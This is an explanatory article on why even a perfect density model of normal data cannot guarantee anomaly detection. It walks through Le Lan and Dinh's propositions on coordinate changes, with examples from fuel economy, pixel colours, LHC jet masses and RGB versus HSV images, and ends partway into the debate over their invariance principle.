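# Can a perfect density model guarantee anomaly detection?

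## What a density model is and how it is used to flag anomalies

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment, an intruder's login, or the vibration of a pump that is about to fail. Labelled anomalies are usually scarce, and the next one may not resemble any earlier one. Most methods therefore learn only what normal data look like and flag whatever departs from that. A density model is one way to do this. It assigns every possible input a number for how densely the normal data lie around it, and the detector flags inputs whose number is low.

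An exact density model lets its user set the detector's false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags. It does not determine the detection rate, the share of anomalies that the detector flags. That rate depends on where the anomalies fall, and even an exact model of the normal data contains no information about that. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) is the best-known statement of this problem. Much of the disagreement about the paper concerns what one may reasonably assume about anomalies to make up for the missing information.

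### Density

Suppose a machine fills each bottle with between 0.9 and 1.1 litres of water, and every amount in that range is equally likely. The total probability of 1 is spread over a range 0.2 litres wide, so the density is 1 / 0.2 = 5 per litre. The density can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, because it is an amount of probability per litre. It grows without limit as the range narrows.

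Multiplying a density by a width gives a probability. With a density of 5 per litre, the chance that a bottle holds between 1.00 and 1.01 litres is 5 × 0.01, or 5%. For a range a tenth as wide the chance is 0.5%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the range narrows, so the chance of exactly one litre is zero. The same is true of every other exact amount, even though each bottle holds one of them. A density therefore compares the probabilities of small ranges of equal width and cannot rank individual values by their probability.

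If the factory measured the same bottles in millilitres, the density would be 0.005 per millilitre. Every density depends on a way of measuring volume, called the base measure, which is usually ordinary length, area or volume in the data's original coordinates. Changing the units multiplies all densities by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but other changes of coordinates can reorder them.

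Most densities vary from point to point. The standard Gaussian, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, has a density of about 0.40 at 0 and about 0.05 at 2. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so its density is a probability per unit of 3,072-dimensional volume. Densities in so many dimensions are often too large or too small to work with easily, so practitioners take the logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which ranks the inputs in the same order. This vocabulary has probably done some harm. Le Lan and Dinh point out that because statisticians call these quantities "likelihoods", it is easy to assume that an unlikely input must have a low one.

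The true density of photographs or network traffic is unknown, so a model has to estimate it from samples. In a few dimensions, it is enough to place a small bump of probability on each training point and add the bumps up. For images, sound and text, researchers use four main types of neural network. A normalizing flow maps each input through a chain of invertible steps to a point in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. It computes the input's density from the simple distribution's density at that point and how much the steps stretch or squeeze space around the input. An autoregressive model predicts each coordinate from those before it, in a fixed order, and multiplies the predictions. Most language models work this way, and because text consists of discrete units, their outputs are probabilities rather than densities. A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a short code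 and reconstructs it, which yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, and its log-likelihood is either bounded in a similar way or computed by numerically solving a differential equation.

### Four meanings of "anomalous"

People call an input anomalous when it is rare, when it has low density, when it lies outside the support of the normal data (the region where their distribution has any probability), or when a different process produced it. These criteria often coincide, so their differences are easy to miss, but an input can also meet one of them and none of the others.

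A thermometer in a cold store might produce three kinds of reading. For 70% of readings, the doors are shut and the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4 °C, a density of 0.35 per degree. For 29%, the doors are open and the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 14 °C, a density of 0.029 per degree. The last 1% come from a calibration routine that warms the probe to within 0.01 °C of 20 °C. These readings fall in a range only 0.02 degrees wide, so their density is 0.5 per degree, the highest of the three.

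| Reading | Cause | Rare? | Low density? | Outside the support? | Another process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.00 °C | calibration | yes (1% of readings) | no (0.5) | no | no |
| 9 °C | open door | no (29%) | yes (0.029) | no | no |
| 3.1 °C | jammed probe | no (70%) | no (0.35) | no | yes |
| 30 °C | fire | yes (never normal) | yes (0) | yes | yes |

Only the fire is anomalous in every sense, because its reading lies outside the support of the normal data, and the normal process never produces such a reading. This is the only case that a perfect density model can decide on its own, and in many problems it never arises. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, and Le Lan and Dinh assume the same of the normal data throughout their paper, so nothing lies outside the support. That leaves the cases in the middle of the table, where a detector that looks for low density flags the open door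 but not the jammed probe.

The literature has not settled on one definition of an anomaly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines anomalies as points whose density under the distribution of normal data is at or below some threshold. It notes that other writers distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly in this narrower sense because it comes from a different distribution, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues drop these distinctions because they consider the methods for finding all three essentially the same. Thomas Dietterich, who co-wrote the review, gives a different definition in his lecture slides, *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*. He defines an anomaly as a point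 generated by a different process from the nominal (that is, normal) points, and treats searching for outliers as a strategy for finding anomalies, justified by their rarity.

If anomalies are defined as low-density points, a perfect density model finds all of them and there is nothing left to investigate. If they are defined as the products of another process, whether they have low density has to be checked, and the answer may differ between applications. The process definition is also closer to what users want, since a bank cares whether a payment is fraudulent and only incidentally whether the amount is unusual.

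Researchers generally test detectors against the process definition too. The benchmark that Dietterich describes starts from 19 public datasets, treats one or more classes in each as anomalous and the rest as normal, and varies the difficulty to produce 11,888 test sets. An alarm is correct if the input belongs to an anomalous class, regardless of its density. Machine-learning papers often use "out-of-distribution" in much the same sense, for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data.

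### Bishop's low-density rule

The standard way to turn a density into a detector goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994). Bishop was concerned that a trained network may give unreliable outputs in routine industrial use, and one likely cause is input that differs significantly from the training data. The paper describes a numerical procedure for assessing how novel an input is and demonstrates it by monitoring oil flow in multi-phase pipelines, which carry a mixture such as oil, water and gas.

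A density-based detector accepts an input x as normal if its density p(x) is above a threshold λ > 0, and flags it otherwise. Users commonly set λ so that the accepted region holds a fixed share of the normal data, such as 95%. To do this, they compute the log-likelihoods of normal inputs held out from training and set log λ at the 5th percentile.

The rule makes sense for Bishop's purpose because a network has little to learn from where training inputs are sparse, so low density is nearly the same thing as the problem he wants to detect. In detecting fraud, intrusion or equipment faults, however, the user wants to know where an input came from, and density is only indirect evidence of that.

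El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, give a notation that makes the difficulty easy to see. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs, Q the distribution of anomalies, and r(x) the probability that the detector flags x, which under Bishop's rule is always 0 or 1. Then

false alarm rate = the average of r(x) when x comes from P

detection rate = the average of r(x) when x comes from Q

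Someone who knows P exactly can calculate the false alarm rate before the detector goes into service and set it to any level they choose. The second line contains Q, which cannot be derived from P.

Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the false alarm rate is set at 5%. The low-density rule then flags everything below −1.96 or above 1.96. If the anomalies follow a Gaussian of the same width centred on 3, the rule flags 85% of them. If the anomalies instead come from a jammed instrument whose readings stay close to the normal average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the nearest flagged value is 39 of those standard deviations away. The detection rate is then effectively zero, even though the density model and the threshold calibration are perfect in both cases.

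A different threshold would not fix the second detector either. The usual check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input. It depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With low density as the anomaly score, the AUROC is about 0.97 for the anomalies centred on 3 and about 0.03 for the jammed instrument. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the ranking is almost exactly backwards, so a detector that flagged *high* density would do very well. But the normal data are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether to flag low or high density.

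A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that catches 85% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs will raise 85 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 inputs. Dietterich notes that false alarms are significant in most applications and that a person then has to examine each alarm.

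### The perfect density model

A perfect density model matches the true density of the normal data everywhere. No such model exists for photographs or network traffic, but the idea is useful because it removes estimation error, the difference between a trained model's density and the true one. Any remaining failures must then come from the method of using density to flag anomalies.

Without assuming a perfect density model, it is hard to say why a real detector fails. For instance, image models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to images similar to it. Several research groups have attributed this to the gap between the model's density and the true one. If they are right, better models would fix the problem. Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption that a correct density would lead to correct classification.

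A decade earlier, El-Yaniv and Nisenson had made a similar assumption with intrusion detection in mind, namely that the learner knows the distribution of normal data exactly. They remarked that this would make almost all of the literature on the subject superfluous, since it had concentrated on guaranteeing a given false alarm rate from a finite sample, which is trivial when the distribution is known. They found that a substantial decision problem remained, because the learner still has to choose which inputs to reject, against an adversary who may choose where to attack.

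If a method fails on some problem even with a perfect density model, more data and larger networks cannot be relied on to fix it. A method that succeeds with a perfect model may still fail with a trained one. A constructed failure also does not show how often such failures occur in practice, because that depends on which anomalies actually turn up. In this thought experiment, a perfect model matches the distribution of *normal* data exactly. Real training sets often contain a few undetected anomalies, so a model that fitted such a set exactly would have learned the wrong distribution.

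### Many regions hold 95% of the probability

A user who wants a 5% false alarm rate needs a region that holds 95% of the normal data, and will flag whatever falls outside it. Le Lan and Dinh observe that infinitely many such regions exist, and give a standard Gaussian as an example. The table below lists three such regions and their detection rates against three kinds of anomaly: a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 centred on 3, the same centred on −3, and the jammed instrument from before.

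| Region accepted as normal | False alarm rate | Detection, anomalies near 3 | Detection, anomalies near −3 | Detection, jammed near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from −1.96 to 1.96 | 5% | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| everything except −0.063 to 0.063 | 5% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 79% |
| everything below 1.645 | 5% | 91% | under 0.001% | 0% |

Judged only by the normal distribution and the false alarm rate, these three detectors are equally good. The second would suit an engineer who suspects jammed instruments, or an auditor who suspects that someone has invented figures and kept them too close to the average. The third suits a clinic concerned only with readings that are too high, where it outperforms the central interval by six percentage points.

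Bishop's rule uses size as an extra criterion and selects the central interval, which is 3.92 units long and is the shortest region that holds 95% of the probability. Density is higher everywhere inside this interval than outside it, so replacing any part of it with an outside stretch of equal probability makes the region longer. The other two regions are infinitely long. In general, the low-density rule accepts the smallest region that holds the required share of the normal data, where size depends on the coordinates used to measure it.

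The best available reason to prefer a small accepted region is that it leaves as much of the space as possible where a point will raise an alarm, which is desirable if an anomaly is equally likely to turn up anywhere. That is a fairly strong assumption about the anomalies. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, show that the low-density rule is optimal when the anomalies have constant density. They add that it can perform arbitrarily badly when the anomalies are far from evenly spread and overlap substantially with the normal data, and they regard the favourable case as extremely unlikely.

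That verdict may be too harsh for practical purposes, since a rule can be useful without being optimal, as the 85% in the table suggests. In a commentary on Le Lan and Dinh's paper, appliedAI TransferLab gives looser conditions under which scoring by density can be expected to work well. The anomalies should overlap little with the normal data, make up much less than half of all inputs, and not be too concentrated in space. The jammed instrument violates the first and last conditions because its readings all lie in nearly the same place, exactly where normal readings are densest.

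## How a change of coordinates changes which inputs have low density

The size of a region depends on the coordinates, so the region that the low-density rule accepts does too. Converting litres to millilitres doesn't change how the inputs rank by density, but many other conversions do, so which inputs a detector flags depends on how someone chose to record the data. This is the central result of a paper by Le Lan and Dinh, posted as a preprint in 2020 and published in the journal *Entropy* in 2021. They prove that a change of coordinates that loses no information can give the inputs almost any densities, even when the density model is perfect.

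### The change-of-variables formula

Some countries rate cars by how far they travel on a given amount of fuel, and others by how much fuel they use over a given distance. Suppose the cars in a fleet range from 5 to 15 kilometres per litre, and the density at x kilometres per litre is proportional to 1/x, so that less efficient cars are more common. A car that travels x kilometres per litre uses y = 100/x litres per 100 kilometres.

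Any small group of similar cars makes up the same share of the fleet in both units. That share is a density multiplied by a width, so the density at y times the width in y must equal the density at x times the width in x. Dividing by the width in y gives the change-of-variables formula in one dimension:

density at y = density at x / |dy/dx|

The divisor |dy/dx| is a stretch factor that measures how many units of the new scale one unit of the old scale covers near that point. Here it equals 100/x², so the conversion spreads the inefficient cars out and crowds the efficient ones together.

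| Car | Density per km/litre | Stretch factor | Density per litre/100 km | Density on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/litre (20 litres/100 km) | 0.182 | 4 | 0.046 | 0.91 |
| 10 km/litre (10 litres/100 km) | 0.091 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| 15 km/litre (6.7 litres/100 km) | 0.061 | 0.44 | 0.137 | 0.91 |

If the records are in kilometres per litre, the low-density rule with a 5% false alarm rate flags the most economical cars, those that do more than 14.2 kilometres per litre. If the records are in litres per 100 kilometres, the rule flags the least economical cars, those that use more than 18.9 litres per 100 kilometres (less than 5.3 kilometres per litre). Both detectors use exact densities and have a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. On a logarithmic scale, every car has the same density, so the rule cannot rank them.

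Statisticians have long known that a change of variable preserves probabilities but generally moves the mode, the point of highest density. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) notes this and also warns against using the maximum value of the likelihood to test whether a model fits the data, because that value depends on the choice of data variable. Using a single input's log-likelihood to measure how well the input fits the normal data has the same problem.

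For inputs with several coordinates, the stretch factor is a ratio of volumes. Let f be the change of coordinates. Near a point x, it turns a tiny cube into a tiny slanted box. The derivatives of each new coordinate with respect to each old one form a square table, the Jacobian matrix J(x), and the absolute value of its determinant is the volume of the box divided by the volume of the cube. The general formula is

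density at f(x) = density at x / |det J(x)|

The change of coordinates subtracts log |det J(x)| from the log-likelihood. This term depends on the input and on f but not on the density model, so improving the model cannot remove it.

The ranking of inputs by density stays the same if the correction is the same for every input. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that this holds for every linear change, including the common practice of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A non-linear change generally stretches some regions more than others, which can change the ranking. The paper also compares two ways of setting the threshold. With a fixed density threshold, even a change of units can affect which inputs the detector flags. Flagging the 1% of inputs with the lowest density avoids that problem,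 but a non-linear change can still alter which inputs those are.

Even a familiar change of coordinates can drastically reorder inputs by density. Le Lan and Dinh take a three-dimensional Gaussian, whose density in ordinary coordinates is highest at the centre. In spherical coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from the centre and two angles, the density gains a factor proportional to r². That factor is zero at the centre, so the centre now has the lowest density.

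Le Lan and Dinh trace the effect to the definition of density as the ratio of probability to a base measure. A change of coordinates doesn't change the probability of any set of inputs, but it replaces the base measure with ordinary volume in the new coordinates. Carrying the old measure over to the new coordinates would leave each input's density unchanged. The difficulty therefore comes from the habit of measuring volume in whatever coordinates the data come in.

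### Coordinates in which every input has the same density

A growth chart converts a child's height into a percentile, the share of children of the same age who are shorter. Heights cluster around the average, but percentiles have the same density everywhere, because one child in a hundred falls between the 49th and 50th percentiles, and one in a hundred between the 99th and 100th. The conversion loses no information, since a doctor can turn the percentile back into a height. But a detector that looks for low density among percentiles would score a child at the 99.99th the same as a child at the 50th.

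The general form of this conversion is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which maps x to the probability F(x) that a normal input is at most x. The slope of F at x is the density p(x), so F stretches the space around x by a factor of p(x), and the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1. F is steep where inputs are dense, which spreads them out, and nearly flat where they are sparse, which pushes them together. For a standard Gaussian, the low-density rule used to flag values beyond ±1.96. The CDF maps these to values below 0.025 and above 0.975, where the density is the same as everywhere between them.

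With several coordinates, the equivalent is a construction called the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, which handles the coordinates one at a time:

- The new first coordinate is the CDF of the old first coordinate.
- The new second coordinate is the CDF of the old second coordinate among inputs that share the same first coordinate.
- Each later coordinate follows the same pattern, conditional on all the coordinates before it.

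appliedAI TransferLab explains why the result is uniform. No new coordinate depends on later old ones, so all entries of the Jacobian matrix above the diagonal are zero, and the determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. These entries are the conditional densities of each coordinate given the earlier ones. Multiplied together, they make up the density of the whole input. The stretch factor therefore equals p(x) again, and the new density is 1 throughout a cube with sides of length 1.

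This works for any density that is positive everywhere on a convex region, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The map is also fairly concrete, since a perfect autoregressive model would supply all the conditional distributions needed to construct it.

In the new coordinates, the low-density rule gives every input the same score. Le Lan and Dinh add that another method, the typicality test, does no better. It flags inputs whose log-likelihood is far above or below the average, but every log-likelihood in the cube is 0.

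They conclude that if it is ambiguous which points of a uniform cube are anomalous, anomaly detection in the original coordinates should be just as hard. This conclusion goes further than the mathematics because it assumes that the original coordinates hold no useful hint about where anomalies fall. Many people would dispute that assumption, along with the related demand that a detector give the same answer in all coordinates. The mathematics does show that the density in the cube cannot single out any input, even though the cube describes every input completely.

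### Coordinates that produce any ranking

Making all densities equal removes the ranking, but Le Lan and Dinh also show how to replace it with another. In their Proposition 1, the normal data again have a density p that is above zero everywhere on a convex region. The proposition states that for any score s(x) that varies continuously with the input x and stays above some fixed positive number, there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates f after which the density at f(x) is exactly s(x).

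The proof alters a single coordinate. Let x have D coordinates and write a for all of them except the last. The map f leaves a as it is and replaces the last coordinate by

z = ∫ p(a, t) / s(a, t) dt, with t running from 0 to the old last coordinate

The quantity inside the integral is always positive, so z increases whenever the old coordinate does, and two different inputs never land on the same point. Because s stays above a fixed positive number, p/s cannot exceed a fixed multiple of p, which keeps the integral finite. The Jacobian matrix has a 1 on the diagonal for each coordinate that f leaves alone. Its last diagonal entry is the derivative of the integral, p(x)/s(x), and everything above the diagonal is zero. The determinant is therefore p(x)/s(x), and the change-of-variables formula gives

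density at f(x) = p(x) / (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x)

For example, the range from −0.063 to 0.063 holds 5% of a standard Gaussian's probability. Let the new density s be 0.1 in this range and 1 elsewhere, apart from a narrow transition that makes it continuous. Since length is probability divided by density, the range grows from 0.126 to 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 units, while the regions on either side, which were infinitely long, shrink to 0.475 units each. A low-density rule with a 5% false alarm rate now flags the middle range, which makes it the same detector that caught most of the readings from the jammed instrument.

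The same method can produce any of the other accepted regions by setting s low on the inputs to be flagged and high on the rest. Users adopt the low-density rule to decide which 5% of the normal data to flag, but the rule can select any 5%, depending on the coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh use this freedom to make the rule fail completely. They choose a ball that contains only normal inputs and less than half of the probability, and set s to 0.1 inside the ball and 1 outside it. In the new coordinates, the detector flags everything in the ball and nothing else, so all of its alarms are false and it misses every anomaly. In other coordinates, the anomalies have the lowest densities and the detector works perfectly. But constructing those coordinates requires the ratio p(x)/s(x) with a score s that is already low for the anomalies, and that score could detect them without the density.

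The proposition proves that such coordinates exist but doesn't show that anyone uses them. Le Lan and Dinh concede that, as far as they know, people rarely design input features to defeat density-based methods. But they warn that a bad actor could use the construction to manipulate a detector without changing its model. The attacker would need to control the preprocessing, and someone with that much access probably has simpler options.

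Their more practical worry is that data often pass through processing steps that nobody fully understands. Manufacturers tuned the colour response of film and image sensors to perform well on the "Shirley card", a standard reference portrait. Software combines several exposures into one picture or shrinks images to a convenient size. None of these steps had anomaly detection as its purpose, but each affects the coordinates in which a detector later measures density. (Shrinking an image also discards information, so it falls outside the propositions, which concern invertible changes.)

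Le Lan and Dinh argue that computing densities on better features than raw pixels does not solve the problem either, even if the features are few, contain only relevant information, and give each meaningful property its own axis. For example, a traffic monitor could describe each vehicle by its length and speed, or equally well by its length and minutes per kilometre. Switching from one description to the other would change the densities much as they changed for the fleet of cars.

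### Exchanging two inputs while the distribution stays the same

The change of coordinates in Proposition 1 generally alters the shape of the distribution of normal data. Proposition 2 shows that, for any two inputs in the interior of a convex region with at least two dimensions, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can exchange their densities and leave the overall distribution exactly as it was. Many methods learn to map data onto a fixed, well-understood distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Measuring density there therefore does not guarantee that ordinary inputs will be near the centre and strange ones on the outskirts.

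Le Lan and Dinh first apply the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, so that the data fill a cube evenly and the two inputs become two points in it. They then aim to turn a ball centred on the points' midpoint until the points trade places. This is like stirring coffee when the milk is already evenly mixed in, which moves every drop but keeps the mixture even.

Such a ball may not fit inside the cube, for instance when both points lie close to the same face. The proof therefore stretches the space at right angles to the line between the points until there is room. This is a linear change, so the data remain evenly spread. Let r₀ be the distance from the midpoint to either point and R the slightly larger radius of the ball. Everything at a distance r from the midpoint, up to R, then turns in a fixed plane through an angle of

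180° × (R − r) / (R − r₀)

At distance r₀ from the midpoint, the rotation angle is 180°, so the two points swap. The angle falls to zero at distance R and nothing moves beyond that, so the map is continuous at the edge of the ball. Points at the same distance from the midpoint rotate together and stay at that distance, so the rotation preserves volume and a uniform distribution stays uniform. Undoing the linear stretch and then the Knothe–Rosenblatt map restores the original distribution with the two inputs exchanged.

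In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is 0.159 at the centre and 0.0018 at a distance of 3, a ratio of 90. A change of coordinates can swap an input at the centre with one at a distance of 3 without changing the overall distribution. This is generally impossible in one dimension, because points on a line cannot move past each other. The only continuous changes of coordinates that preserve a one-dimensional distribution either leave every point in place or reverse the order of the percentiles.

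This is a serious objection to detectors that score an input by where a neural network places it in a Gaussian. Two networks could both reproduce the Gaussian perfectly and still place different inputs in its outskirts. The objection does not apply to a normalizing flow's density for the original input, because that density includes the stretch factor of the network's map. Two perfect flows would assign the same density to an input even if their maps differed. The proposition also concerns only two chosen inputs and those close enough to move with them, and the construction can confine the disturbance to a thin region around the path between the two. It does not show that a whole class of anomalies would end up in the centre of the Gaussian.

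### White, black and dark grey pixels

The propositions rely on coordinates built for the purpose. Le Lan and Dinh also give an example where a perfect density model leads to a strange result in plain pixel values. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which they treat as continuous. Black pixels have all three values between 0 and 10, so they fill a cube of volume 1,000. Dark grey pixels have all three between 10 and 11, and white pixels between 255 and 256, so each of these colours fills a cube of volume 1.

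A pixel is dark grey with probability 1/10,000. Otherwise, it is white with probability α and black with probability 1 − α, where α is chosen to make white and black equally dense. White has a density of 0.9999 × α, and black has a density of 0.9999 × (1 − α)/1,000 because its probability is spread over a volume a thousand times larger. These are equal when 1,000α = 1 − α, so α = 1/1001. A text version of the paper prints α as 1001⁻³, about one in a billion. The exponent must be a misprint, because it would make white far less dense than dark grey, and the rule would flag white first. The paper also gives both densities as about 10⁻³, which agrees with 1/1001.

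Le Lan and Dinh draw 15,625 such pixels and arrange them in a 125 by 125 image. The table gives the expected number of pixels of each colour, their density, and their density after squaring every red, green and blue value.

| Colour | Expected pixels | Density in pixel values | Density in squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15,608 | 0.0010 | above 10⁻⁷ |
| White | 15.6 | 0.0010 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
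| Dark grey | 1.6 | 0.0001 | about 10⁻⁸ |

A viewer sees white specks scattered on a black background and would call the specks anomalies. The low-density rule cannot separate the specks from the background because the two have equal density. It can only flag the one or two dark grey pixels, which the viewer would hardly notice. The typicality test gives the same result.

There is some reason to flag the dark grey pixels, since they are ten times rarer than the white ones. The white pixels are a thousand times rarer than the black ones but count as equally normal because the white pixels resemble one another so closely, and this is harder to defend. The cold store's calibration readings had a high density for the same reason.

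Squaring the brightness values, as in the last column, stretches bright values much more than dark ones. White becomes the least dense colour by a factor of more than a thousand, so the rule now flags the specks that the viewer would pick. Squaring is also a realistic change of coordinates, because image files usually store brightness on a compressed scale, and squaring the stored values roughly recovers the physical amount of light. A detector would therefore flag white if it worked in units of light, but dark grey if it worked in the stored values.

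Real pixel values are whole numbers, and a discrete input has a probability rather than a density, which relabelling cannot change. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their propositions do not carry over directly to discrete data. They argue that people make similarly arbitrary choices earlier, when they decide which inputs count as the same and how to divide them into units. In text, these choices include how to split words into pieces, whether to merge the different forms of a word, and which language to use.

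### Jet masses and their logarithms

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, look for collisions that the established theory of particles does not explain. They do not know what a new particle would look like, so many proposed searches estimate the density of ordinary collisions and flag collisions where that density is low. Kasieczka and colleagues wanted to alert these physicists to the role of coordinates, which they tested first on artificial data and then on simulated collisions.

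The artificial data have two coordinates. In each, background events follow a standard Gaussian, and signal events follow a Gaussian of the same width centred on 1. Kasieczka and colleagues trained three detectors. An autoencoder compresses the two numbers into one, reconstructs them, and uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. A normalizing flow estimates the background density and treats events with low density as anomalous. A classifier learns to distinguish a sample of pure background from a mixed sample in which 10% of events are signal.

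They trained each detector on the original coordinates, on the CDF of each coordinate, and on tanh(x + 2), a function that levels off for large values. The autoencoder and the flow performed reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed after the CDF change. After the tanh change they did worse than guessing, systematically discarding signal events and keeping background. The classifier found the signal equally well in all three sets of coordinates.

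A calculation with the exact densities shows that the flow would have failed even with perfect training. In the original coordinates, a perfect density model would achieve an AUROC of about 0.70. After the CDF change, the background density is the same everywhere, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The tanh change squeezes high values together. Background values of −1 and 1 both have a density of 0.24 before the change, but 0.58 and 24.5 after it. Signal events cluster around 1, where the background density is now especially high.

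The classifier avoids this problem because it estimates how much more common an event is in one sample than in the other, and the stretch factor cancels in that ratio. However, a tenth of its mixed sample consisted of the anomalies to be detected, an advantage that many users lack.

Kasieczka and colleagues acknowledge that these coordinate changes are contrived. Their second test uses a change that physicists make routinely. The data are simulated collisions from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge for anomaly detection methods. Each collision produces jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The masses m₁ and m₂ of the two leading jets are informative measurements. Because these masses vary over a wide range, researchers often replace them with their logarithms.

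The stretch factor of a logarithm is 1/m, so the density of an event in logarithmic coordinates is its density in the masses themselves multiplied by m₁ × m₂. This raises the density of events with heavy jets relative to events with light ones. The hypothetical new particles in the simulation have masses of 500 and 100 GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the mass of a proton). Taking logarithms makes an event with jets of those masses 100 times denser relative to an event whose jets are a tenth as heavy, so it looks more normal.

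Kasieczka and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on background events in each set of coordinates and selected the 1% of events to which it assigned the lowest density. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. That is well above the roughly 1% expected from two random selections of this size, but an analyst who followed up the flagged events would still study mostly different collisions depending on the coordinates. Some of the disagreement may come from estimation error, because the true densities are unknown and each flow learned only an approximation. The factor m₁ × m₂ would make the selections differ even without estimation error.

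Changing the coordinates again affected how well the autoencoder and the flow found the simulated signal, but not how well the classifier did. The effect was larger for the autoencoder, whose reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of density. Kasieczka and colleagues recommend running density-based searches in several sets of coordinates rather than abandoning such searches, because the best coordinates depend on the signal and nobody can identify them in advance.

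### Colour images in RGB and HSV

Most image models read each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Graphics software often uses hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead, which describe a colour's shade, vividness and brightness. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) measured how much switching from RGB to HSV changes the likelihood of real photographs. They used the first 20 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

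Dauncey and colleagues report the shift in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of coordinates, here 3,072. A lower figure means a more likely image. The shift is the base-2 logarithm of the stretch factor, divided by 3,072. The stretch factor does not depend on the density model, so they could calculate it without training one, and the result holds for every model of these images, including a perfect one.

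Switching to HSV raised the bits per dimension for all 20 images, by between 0.18 and 1.76. A constant increase would leave the images' ranking unchanged, but this one varies by up to 1.58 between images. For comparison, Dauncey and colleagues quote earlier results in which a single model averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The averages for these two quite different datasets are only 1.07 apart, so the effect of the colour system varies more between individual images than the average likelihood does between the datasets. A detector may well accept an image in RGB and flag the same image in HSV.

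Drab photographs look more anomalous in HSV than in RGB because the change of coordinates stretches dark and greyish pixels most. Let V be the largest of a pixel's three colour values and C the gap between the largest and the smallest, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The stretch factor is proportional to 1/(V × C), so it grows as a pixel gets darker or greyer. In a nearly grey pixel, a tiny change in one colour can move the hue halfway around the colour wheel, so the map spreads similar pixels far apart, which lowers their density. A vivid red pixel with values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 has V × C = 0.48, and a greyish one with values of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.40 has 0.0084. Switching to HSV therefore lowers the greyish pixel's density 57-fold relative to the red one's, and such factors multiply over the 1,024 pixels of an image.

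The upper end of the range is probably less exact than it looks, because the formula breaks down for perfectly grey pixels, where C is zero and hue is undefined. Dauncey and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to every pixel before calculating, to make the whole-number values continuous, so the result for grey areas depends on how much noise they added. They also measured only CIFAR-10 images, so their results don't show whether the switch would narrow or widen the gap between the two datasets.

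## Whether a detector should give the same answer in every coordinate system

Recording a payment in different units should not make it look fraudulent, and this intuition extends naturally to any other way of recording it that loses no information. Le Lan and Dinh make this a formal requirement, which the low-density rule violates. The requirement is the most disputed part of their paper, because a detector that learns only from normal data can hardly meet it and still be useful.

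### The invariance principle

The argument has five steps:

1. Whether something is anomalous is a fact about the underlying event. An input is only a record of the event, just as a photograph records an object under a particular light, lens and sensor.
2. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information that the record contains about the event.
3. With unlimited data and capacity, a detector should therefore reach the same verdict in all such coordinates.
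4. The low-density rule reaches different verdicts in different coordinates, even with a perfect density model.
5. Anyone who uses the rule is therefore assuming something about the coordinates, usually without stating it.

The third step, which Le Lan and Dinh call their principle, is that with infinite data and capacity, the result of a detection method "should be invariant to any continuous invertible reparametrization." They accept that well-chosen features help a learner with limited data. But they expect this benefit to fade as the data grow, so that in the ideal case the choice of features no longer affects the result.

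Le Lan and Dinh support the principle by comparing anomaly detection to classification. Researchers have trained image classifiers on raw pixels, JPEG files, features from other networks and even encrypted images, always with the same labels. Le Lan and Dinh also give a geometric example, in which a point's class depends on whether it lies more than one unit from the origin. In ordinary coordinates, the perfect classifier checks whether the squared coordinates add up to more than 1. In spherical coordinates, it checks whether the distance r is greater than 1. The formulas differ, but every point gets the same class, and a powerful enough learner could find either formula from labelled examples. Since anomaly detection also sorts inputs into two classes, Le Lan and Dinh expect its answers to stay the same when the coordinates change.

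A detector could, in principle, give the same answer in every coordinate system. Changing coordinates doesn't change the probability of any set of events, so a user could map a flagged set from one system to another without affecting the false alarm rate.

### Why the comparison with classification fails

The paper's reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept the principle. appliedAI TransferLab reports that they appreciated the challenge to current practice but rejected the paper quite strongly, mainly because they disagreed with the principle.

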